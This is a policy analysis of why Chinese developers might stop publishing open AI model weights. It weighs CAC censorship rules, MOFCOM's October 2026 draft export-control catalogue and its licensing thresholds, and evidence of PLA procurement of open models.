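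Some Chinese scholars want binding controls on open release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a roundtable convened by a division of the Supreme People's Court. Under the proposal, developers of ordinary open models would file with a regulator, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology that bears directly on national security would in principle not be published. By late July, the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to a general audience through a commentary account it runs.

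None of this had become law by August. Morrison Foerster's list of Chinese AI rules includes version 3.0 of the framework but no binding measure devoted to open models. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft. If the CAC adopted a filing requirement for weights, the first visible effect might be a longer gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights, which outsiders could easily mistake for a commercial delay.

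An informal instruction would be harder still to detect. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". An official can make the request in a meeting or by telephone without leaving a public record, so the lack of a published ban is only weak evidence that nobody has asked. The CAC also has many routine matters to raise with companies. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against missing filings, weak content review, poor handling of training data and unlabelled AI content, and in June it opened a public site for complaints.

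### How the rules on humanlike AI looked from outside

In July 2026 several of China's largest technology companies removed a popular feature because of a CAC rule on AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rule, which the CAC and four other agencies published on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

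On 4 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both announced that on 15 July users would lose the agents they had created. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that both set 15 October as the last day for recovering the data. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026).

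The rule did not ban AI companions for adults. But *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reported that the CAC had not yet published the detailed standards. The companies therefore could not know what would satisfy it. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate app, and analysts expected other firms to move risky features out of their main products too. The rule's maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, is too small to explain this caution. The companies apparently chose to disappoint their users rather than test an unclear rule on their most important apps.

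*China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that Doubao's notice attributed the change to product adjustments, while Lv reported that both companies cited uncertainty about the rule. Someone who had read only Doubao's notice might have taken the change for an ordinary business decision. But both companies' changes fell on the day the rule took effect, which showed that the rule was the real reason.

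A vague CAC rule on open models could have a similar effect. Companies might withhold all new weights until the standards became clear, even if officials had wanted only an assessment of the most capable models. American officials would then overestimate how much Beijing had intended to restrict releases. The comparison works less well for informal pressure, because the rule on humanlike AI had been public for three months before the features disappeared.

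### Whether open weights threaten censorship

Political control is the usual explanation for why the CAC would want to stop the release of weights. Sheehan and Singer consider control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Those rules depend on a provider that can filter answers, keep records and report offenders, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no provider. A user with some technical skill can also train away the model's refusals. A dissident could then use the model to write banned material in any quantity without alerting anyone. At the court roundtable in May, another participant, Gu Lingyun, worried that neither the developer nor the regulator can tell where the files go once people have altered them and passed them on.

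Webster thinks this is an unlikely reason for a clampdown. A dissident who produces banned text still has to distribute it. Anyone who goes online in China and posts on the large platforms passes through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to mobilise people at scale, with or without AI. Developers also train models to follow some political restrictions before releasing the weights. The most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster adds that discontent wide enough to overwhelm the state's targeted repression would threaten the government even without language models.

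The hardware argument is the weakest part of this reply, because it holds for Kimi K3 but not for a small Qwen model on a laptop. Political training built into a model also does little if users can train it away. The point about distribution is much stronger, because the owner of a laptop model still needs a platform to reach a large audience. A ban on Chinese weights would not do much to stop a determined user, who could look for a foreign open model with no Chinese political training.

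Past practice also supports Webster. Chinese companies have published small models for years, and an official worried mainly about censorship would have had reason to stop those first. Analysts who predicted a regulatory response in July, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap with American models, were thinking of cyberattacks and biological weapons (Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

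Still, the CAC acts against more than threats to the Communist Party's rule. The Interim Measures also forbid obscenity, false information and harm to the nation's image. If a modified Chinese model became notorious for any of these, officials might well pressure its developer. They would be more likely to demand retraining or a delay from that company than to halt releases across the industry.

### What CAC pressure would change

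The CAC's powers cover services in mainland China, so a halt it caused should also affect products there. A company might postpone its chatbot, remove features from it or add identity checks at about the time it stopped publishing weights. Chinese sites that host model files might take some down or ask for proof of filing, as app stores now must for AI companions. Sales of API access abroad could continue, because the Interim Measures do not cover them.

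If the Cyberspace Administration were behind the halt, several companies would probably stop publishing weights on or near the same date, especially if a new rule had set one. Commercial closures would be more spread out. A halt meant to protect censorship should also include small models, because ordinary people can run them at home, while a commercial halt would probably leave them out.

If anyone gave a reason for withholding weights, it would probably concern illegal content, training data or an incomplete filing. A reference to "safety" alone would be much less specific, because Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, as Webster notes. Z.ai promised to open GLM-5.4 after "safety hardening", which could refer to political content, hacking or both.

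The closures of November 2026 do not fit this pattern well. Only Alibaba and Z.ai were involved, and Alibaba still planned to open smaller models. Both companies went ahead with their paid services, which they could hardly have done if the CAC had objected to the models' outputs. On 27 November, People's Daily Online presented Moonshot's release of the K3.1 Pro weights as an example of China's contribution to open-source AI. That would have been an odd article to publish during a campaign against open weights, though the newspaper might not have known about a private instruction.

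## Withholding because the state protects models as national technology

Export controls can directly keep a model from foreigners. The CAC is poorly placed to do this because it regulates what people in mainland China can use. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, led private talks on AI export controls in the summer of 2026, and in October it published a draft that would cover the strongest Chinese models. If the ministry refused permission to publish these models, foreign users would stop getting new weights even if the developers wanted to release them.

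A government has an obvious reason to stop its companies from publishing model weights once their models are worth protecting. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on its podcast in July that Chinese regulators had not previously had to consider what foreign companies might extract from open Chinese models. An official in Beijing could reasonably object to letting anyone in the United States download and build on Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, while Washington was restricting the sale of American chips to China.

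### When a technology becomes a security matter

Political scientists call the process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, leaders can take exceptional measures that normal political rules would not allow. Otherwise, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

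By this test, a government that mentions national security in a trade rule has not necessarily securitized anything, because officials in most countries use the phrase freely and licensing exports is ordinary administrative work. The test is also harder to apply in China than in a democracy. The audience that matters there is probably senior party officials, other ministries and company managers, who talk in private, so outsiders have to judge mainly by the measures the government takes.

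The government's treatment of Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, comes closest to passing. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the company became famous in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase, even though Manus was based in Singapore, and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

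Schaefer thinks the case changed how Chinese regulators see technology. They realised they had few tools to stop valuable technology from leaving, and she expected them to create more. But the buyer of a company gets its staff, its code and everything they make afterwards, while someone who downloads weights gets one finished model. Officials could therefore forbid the sale of an AI company and consistently allow the release of a model's weights.

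The same distinction applies to the curbs on foreign travel by AI staff that the press reported in May 2026. If the reports are right, the curbs are good evidence that some officials see AI as a security matter, because restrictions on people are difficult to present as trade administration. But they protect the knowledge of how to train the next model, and much of that knowledge stays private when a company publishes weights.

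### The American example and the July talks

Chinese officials could also point to US restrictions on access to American models. The Executive Brief's *China’s trillion-parameter AI push accelerates as US export controls tighten access* described the United States as moving to block foreign access to leading American software through "unprecedented export controls". Chang (2026) covered the same Chinese models on 19 June in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Anthropic also decided that summer to cut international access to Fable 5. Public accounts of the June measures give little detail, but the details matter less here than the fact that the US government had begun to help decide which foreigners could use the best American models.

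Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) said on 8 July that China knew the US government was working with American companies to control access to dangerous tools such as Mythos, and that "Beijing wants a similar function." At the time, no Chinese regulator had a standard procedure for blocking a model before release or choosing who could use it.

Reuters had reported the day before that Chinese officials had been meeting technology companies about limiting foreign access to advanced AI models. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the meetings, and the companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises the proposals, which covered open and closed models, including ones not yet released. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or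 steal the technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Two weeks later the Financial Times reported further consultations. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names the same three companies and again describes MOFCOM as in charge. The talks now extended to chips. One proposal was to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Another was to examine foreign takeovers more closely, especially of companies that build agents.

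These measures would have been exceptional, but they were proposals made in private meetings and described by anonymous sources. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stressed in July that officials had decided nothing, and that the options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The ministry ended up much closer to light registration.

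### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. It would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of these and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence.

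China has two export control systems, and its choice between them gives some indication of its intent. According to a newsletter archived at Personal Learnings, the dual-use system, under the Export Control Law of 2020, is the one Beijing has used against the United States by restricting critical minerals, while a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies has managed civilian technologies since 2001 with much less publicity. When the ministries last revised the catalogue, in July 2025, they added a method of making battery materials and deleted traditional Chinese building techniques, the latter recorded in the translator's note in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Because the catalogue had covered such techniques, it does not look like a tool of emergency politics.

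The catalogue can still serve political ends. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

Three of the prohibited AI items matter most for models:

- models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law;
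- high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work;
- technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI.

The restricted items are broader. One covers models of any size trained on "important data", a lower data category. Another covers AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. Others cover chip design, computing clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, and agents that pass tests such as breaking a task into at least 20 steps or choosing reliably among 200 tools.

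According to 荣's summary of the annex, a large model's core technology is restricted if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the global top ten for capability.

The first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, also appeared in a framework that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, which would have controlled the export of some model weights. The framework exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

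The compute threshold may be the least important of the three for Chinese developers. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token; Alibaba's Flash-Next uses 6 billion of 125 billion. A model with 3 trillion weights that used 50 billion per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but it would still exceed the parameter threshold.

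The third threshold is harder to apply because neither the ministry's explanation nor 荣's summary specifies which ranking a company should use, and a model ranked second in the world in October can drop several places by late December.

| Model | Threshold it meets | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Public since July | Outside the controls |
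| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Public since August | Public version outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Global top ten; only 1.6 trillion parameters | Public | Outside the controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Second on one leading index at launch | Public since November | Registration due before release |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion parameters | Closed | Restricted, but API sales are free |

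The first three models are exempt because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption presumably covers only what the developer published. Alibaba kept image processing out of the public version of Qwen3.8-Max, so the withheld part could still need a licence.

### How the draft treats an open release

The ministry promises an automatic licence for future open-source model releases. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces its spokesperson's answers, which list open-source release among several kinds of export that would get this licence, with approval "basically" on filing. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports under its headline that models above 2 trillion parameters face restrictions, but developers who open them in future can get the automatic licence.

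This settles Schaefer's question from July about whether posting weights online is an export at all. The ministry evidently thinks it is, since an open release would otherwise not need any licence. MOFCOM would therefore have a written legal basis for requiring developers to come to it before publishing, which the CAC lacks.

The draft does not cover online access. A Chinese company can sell access to a restricted model abroad through an API, website, app or hosted software, because the technology stays in China. But installing the model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export. The company gets an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud abroad or a similarly low-risk arrangement.

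This is an odd rule for a government determined to keep the strongest Chinese models from foreigners. If Moonshot privately installed a new model at a German bank, it might need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the same weights for everyone, including the bank, it would get a licence almost at once. The rule makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to control quiet transfers like the Manus case, know about open releases in advance and keep the praise those releases earn China abroad.

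Compared with the ideas that companies heard in the summer, the draft is mild.

| Idea reported in July | October draft |
|---|---|
| Restrict foreign access to the strongest models | API, web and app access stay free |
| Limit transfers of weights abroad | Licence above the thresholds, automatic for open-source release |
| Stop foreign manufacture of Chinese-designed chips | Automatic licence for manufacture abroad |
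| Examine foreign takeovers more closely | Registration when control of a listed technology passes abroad |
| Punish leaks as national security offences | Nothing comparable in the ministry's explanation |

Lobbying may account for some of the difference. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the ministries had kept adjusting the AI items since the first version, and that the published one reflected many of the companies' concerns.

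Official descriptions of the revision's purpose vary with the audience. According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it targeted no country, and also warned that malicious-code technology could endanger national security and "the common security of mankind". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted the phrase "necessary step" in its headline and referred to preventing the outflow of core technologies. The account 玉渊谭天 was franker than either, describing the aim as a national ability to identify and cut off dangerous transfers within complex international business, and to shape the world's rules.

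On the evidence so far, the ministries have claimed that a few technologies, mainly automated hacking, pose a serious threat, and have treated the rest as trade administration. They followed the normal rules by publishing numerical criteria, citing the Foreign Trade Law and inviting comments for a month, whereas securitization in the strict sense means setting those rules aside.

### Whether the ministry could refuse

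Developers would still have to apply for an automatic licence. For goods, China has long used such licences chiefly to monitor trade, and MOFCOM must grant one to anyone who applies properly. If the same principle applies to models, MOFCOM could not lawfully refuse a developer who wanted to publish. But the spokesperson's explanation does not specify grounds for refusal, a deadline or an appeal procedure, and the word "basically" leaves some room for exceptions. According to 玉渊谭天, the companies' main concern now is whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

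Officials would have a better chance of stopping a release if they classed the model as a prohibited technology, because no licence is available for one. They could find that its training data included core data. A frontier model is trained on so much text that its developer might struggle to prove that none of it was core data.

They could also invoke the item on malicious code, which the ministry describes as technology that could attack critical infrastructure or get around national security defences. This item could cover only specialised tools for producing malware, or any general model that writes working attack code when asked, as the best models increasingly can. The narrow reading is more natural because the draft puts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, a closely related skill, in the restricted group, where the automatic licence is available. The spokesperson also said that products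 made with a listed technology fall outside the controls. A broad reading would prohibit the export of most future frontier models and make the three thresholds pointless.

Developers may not want to rely on that. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched a week after the draft came out. It must have done so before the draft was published, so the published text can't have been the cause. But leading companies had known for months what officials were considering, and a developer that expected a rule on malicious code would have had good reason to make its open model worse at writing such code.

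Comments closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue by early December, and the previous revision, which took more than six months, suggests that this would have been surprisingly soon. They released the draft of that revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and Zhong (2025) reported the final version in mid-July in *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published*. At the same pace, the AI items would become final around the end of April 2027, and the ministries could change the terms for open release before then.

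### The October registrations

Companies must already register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. This requirement began on 16 October and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Exporting includes selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, or passing control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner. The requirement also applies to exports that a company has started but not finished. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

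On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 announced in a post that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released technology openly and licensed it for use overseas. The post did not name the models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reported that neither company immediately answered questions about this.

English headlines described the step as clearance and approval, which overstates it. Under the interim rule, a company tells the ministry what it is about to export, and the published explanation mentions no decision by the ministry in reply. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. An account tied to the state broadcaster also had a motive for spreading the news, because its post was written to answer rumours that China was closing off AI exports.

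Even so, the registrations are useful evidence, because two leading companies went through the new procedure in less than a week. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because its timing is on record. The company launched the model a week after the registration duty began and published the weights within two weeks, about as quickly as it had published Kimi K3's before anyone had to register. Whatever Moonshot had to file did not visibly delay the release of the strongest open model in the world.

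### Xi's speech and Alibaba's change of course

On 17 July, between the two news reports on MOFCOM's talks, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many listeners took this as an endorsement of open weights by the one person who could overrule every ministry. State media wrote as if he had settled the matter. Within two weeks Xinhua was praising open-weight models as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, and the China Daily opinion article *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argued that such models would keep AI from belonging only to large corporations.

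Xi's line about openness was the first of four points. In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that remains safe and controllable. Webster recognises an old formula in this pairing. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI also give the two equal weight. On this reading, Xi told officials to pursue both aims and left them to decide what to do when the two conflict.

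Schaefer accepts parts of both readings. She notes that Chinese leaders often list principles in order of priority, so it matters that openness came first, and she saw no intention to retreat from open source. She also expected a sharp increase in regulation. The October draft largely fits her view, since it supports open release in principle but makes developers report to the ministry first.

Another reason to doubt that the speech was a simple endorsement is that the Chinese term for open source is so broad. Officials could stop the release of the two or three strongest models each year and continue to praise thousands of smaller ones without contradicting Xi.

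Some observers believe that the speech, or a private message to the same effect, pushed Alibaba to promise an open Qwen 3.8 two days later. Rivalry with Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on the day of the speech, explains the timing equally well. Alibaba had taken part in MOFCOM's talks about limiting foreign access, so it would surely have known if the ministry objected to the release. The publication of Qwen3.8-Max in August is therefore decent evidence that the state allowed it, but weak evidence that the state asked for it. If there was a request, it did not last, because Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max three months later and no official is known to have complained.

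### Signs of a halt to protect technology

If the state decided to keep the strongest models in the country, the halt would probably follow the catalogue's thresholds. Developers would stop publishing models that have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten, and would continue to publish small ones. Old weights would stay online because they are already public. Some companies might build models just below 2 trillion parameters, although any that ranked in the top ten would still be covered.

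A state restriction would also require Moonshot and DeepSeek to stop publishing weights. Because they have the most to gain from publishing, their stopping would be stronger evidence of a state restriction than Alibaba's. All the companies would probably stop on the same date, such as the day the final catalogue takes effect, or each would stop with its first large release after that date.

Chinese businesses would keep their access through hosted services or private copies. Foreigners could keep buying API access if the October draft still applied. A stricter government might cut off some countries and supply others. The draft already includes a promise of easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. Other restrictions on technology leaving China, such as those on takeovers, staff travel and installation at foreign customers' sites,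 would probably tighten at about the same time.

Schaefer herself guessed that regulators would delay the publication of weights rather than stop it. She thought they would let companies offer a new model online immediately but make them wait for a security assessment or licence before publishing its weights. The gap between the two releases, normally ten days to two weeks, would then grow to months at several companies at once.

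Schaefer thinks Chinese companies are almost the only suppliers of cheap AI that customers can control themselves, and that Beijing would throw away the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad if it permanently banned publishing weights. This is the best reason to doubt that the state will order a ban while Chinese models are still catching up. That reason would be weaker if a Chinese company took a clear lead, because customers would then pay for access on whatever terms they could get.

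Restricting open releases might take only a small rule change. If the ministries removed open-source release from the list of exports that qualify for an automatic licence, every developer above the thresholds would need individual permission. Whether the final catalogue keeps open-source release on that list therefore deserves more attention than most official speeches about openness.

One pattern does favour this explanation. Reuters named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in MOFCOM's talks, and at the start of December those were the three leading developers whose newest flagship models were closed. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which Reuters did not name, had all published the weights of theirs. Three companies picked at random from the six would match the closed ones one time in 20. Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the comment period on the draft ended.

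However, a ministry that wants to discuss exports will naturally invite the largest firms, and Alibaba and ByteDance are large firms with other products to sell alongside a closed model. ByteDance also routinely keeps its best image and video generators closed. Alibaba published its largest model a month after the talks became public, when fear of new controls should have been greatest. By November it had less to fear, since the draft offered an automatic licence and the only duty in force was to register. Z.ai has promised to publish GLM-5.4. If it does so within a few weeks, the two lists will no longer match.

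## Withholding to reserve models for military or intelligence use

A halt could also mean that the Chinese state had directed developers towards military or intelligence work and wanted to keep the resulting models from its rivals. Many officials in Washington would be ready to believe this, because the US government already accuses several of the leading developers of helping China's armed forces. Some of the evidence for these accusations is good, but most of it concerns models that anyone can download, so it does not show that the military needs companies to stop publishing.

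### The case for a military reading

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of involving civilian companies and universities in modernising the armed forces. Beijing has encouraged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the state-owned arms companies to work more closely with the civilian sector, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that China's 2017 national AI plan covered military uses as well as manufacturing and health care. Civilian firms that adapt their products for the military can receive subsidies and tax incentives, according to The Decoder.

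A Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse a direct request from an intelligence agency to stop publishing weights. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how much "in accordance with law" limits the duty, but few companies would want to test it in a Chinese court. Because of the secrecy requirement, a developer that stopped publishing at an agency's request could not lawfully say so, and would probably cite costs or safety instead.

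In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. If Chinese AI companies stopped publishing weights, that would be weaker evidence of military use, because they have several ordinary reasons to stop, whereas the physicists had no commercial reason to stop publishing on fission.

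The most specific recent evidence of contact with the Chinese military concerns Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November report by two US House committees. The committees said that people associated with a bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have wanted to buy something, get help with a model they had already downloaded, or ask Z.ai to withhold its next one.

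### How the military obtains commercial AI

CSET studied 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and identified 1,560 winning organisations. Established defence companies and institutes led, but newer vendors and research institutions also played an important part. Nearly three-quarters of a group of 338 winners reported no state ownership.

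The PLA already relied on civilian suppliers in 2020. An earlier CSET study of contracts from that year found that most of the 273 AI equipment suppliers it covered were private technology companies founded after 2010. Many had received equipment, staff or money from the state, directly or indirectly. A private AI company's military contract is therefore poor evidence that the state has recently changed the company's direction. Both studies relied on documents the PLA chose to publish, so neither could count classified work.

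The PLA can use open models without dealing with the developer. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces.

Reuters investigated the same subject and counted fewer cases. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. In the version published by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters acknowledges that it could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders. Communist Party officials had promoted the P60, made by the state arms maker Norinco, as an early military use of DeepSeek, according to an excerpt on OODA Loop. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Norinco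 and the defence ministry did not respond to Reuters.

The House committees found newer notices, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a similar one from March 2025.

| Notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM | A model to adapt on a military office network |
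| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui Province |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and agent development on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

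A cyber range is a training environment where staff practise attacking and defending computers. The PLA sought "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both range notices, so they may belong to one project, and counting them separately could exaggerate the demand. All six notices describe what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

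According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, Chinese intelligence units very likely use domestic models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and foreign ones from Meta and OpenAI. In December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with human intelligence, intercepted signals and other kinds of intelligence.

### What the US government alleges

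Congress requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the legal definition covers not only arms makers but also firms "affiliated" with certain government bodies and firms that contribute to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been listed since 2025, so the list now included three of China's most prominent AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had posted a similar list in February and withdrawn it within minutes, without explanation.

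The Pentagon has been banned from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from June 2027 a second ban will cover many purchases of their products through other suppliers. A listing does not stop American businesses from using a company's models.

Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in June over its 1260H listing. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reports that the Pentagon had said Alibaba was affiliated with the commission that manages state assets, and that it contributed to the defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba replied that it had no relationship with the commission and held no military licence. It said every company in China, including American ones, had to comply with the ministry, and argued in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate." According to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US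 defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), a spokesperson also denied that the company had any part in military-civil fusion.

Neither of those grounds is about Qwen. The procurement notices are better evidence that the PLA wants Alibaba's models, although they do not show that Alibaba supplied them. If a company labeled a "Chinese military company" stopped publishing weights in 2027, the label would not be independent proof of a military motive.

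The courts have not settled the matter. On 26 October, a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction that protects Pentagon contractors whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba, but leaves the company on the list (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). In August, biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won an injunction that blocked its own listing. The same month, an appeals court ordered reconsideration of a case brought by drone maker DJI because it saw merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. The government may have better evidence in classified files, but outsiders cannot assess it.

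Beijing treats the list as a political act. It retaliated in June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities and excluding the products of 46 American companies from government procurement, as MOFCOM (2026) confirmed at a press conference.

The allegations against Z.ai are more directly about AI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed the company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and accused it of advancing China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that four of the company's founders joined research partly funded by an institute that Britain's security service described as having "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security. The service did not mention Z.ai or the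 project in its alert.

American officials also considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List over alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. Collins (2026) says in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company can therefore be left off the list for diplomatic reasons rather than for lack of evidence.

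Other complaints about DeepSeek concern its online service. In April 2025, the House select committee on China called its website and app a direct channel for gathering Americans' private data, according to CyberScoop. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the US government cited servers in China among its reasons for a ban at federal agencies in October 2026. Neither complaint applies to weights that an American company runs itself.

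### Why military use does not require a halt

A PLA unit can download a published model, copy it to a network with no internet connection and use it without telling the developer. The May 2026 request listed four model families that had to run entirely on an internal network, and the developers of all four had published weights. An open model is more convenient than a closed one for this purpose because the unit needs no agreement with the developer and can give copies to as many contractors as it likes.

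The PLA can also keep its own version secret while the original stays public. If an institute trains DeepSeek further on intercepted messages, the secret material ends up in the institute's copy, and the published files do not change. Foreign programmers test the public model, find its faults and show how to run it more cheaply. Luong describes how wide adoption of open models speeds up their improvement, so a military planner might reasonably want this outside work to continue.

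The PLA would probably use the best Chinese models whether or not their weights were public, so withholding the weights is weak evidence of military use. PLA interest in commercial language models goes back at least to October 2024, before DeepSeek published R1, yet Chinese companies released many more open models over the following two years.

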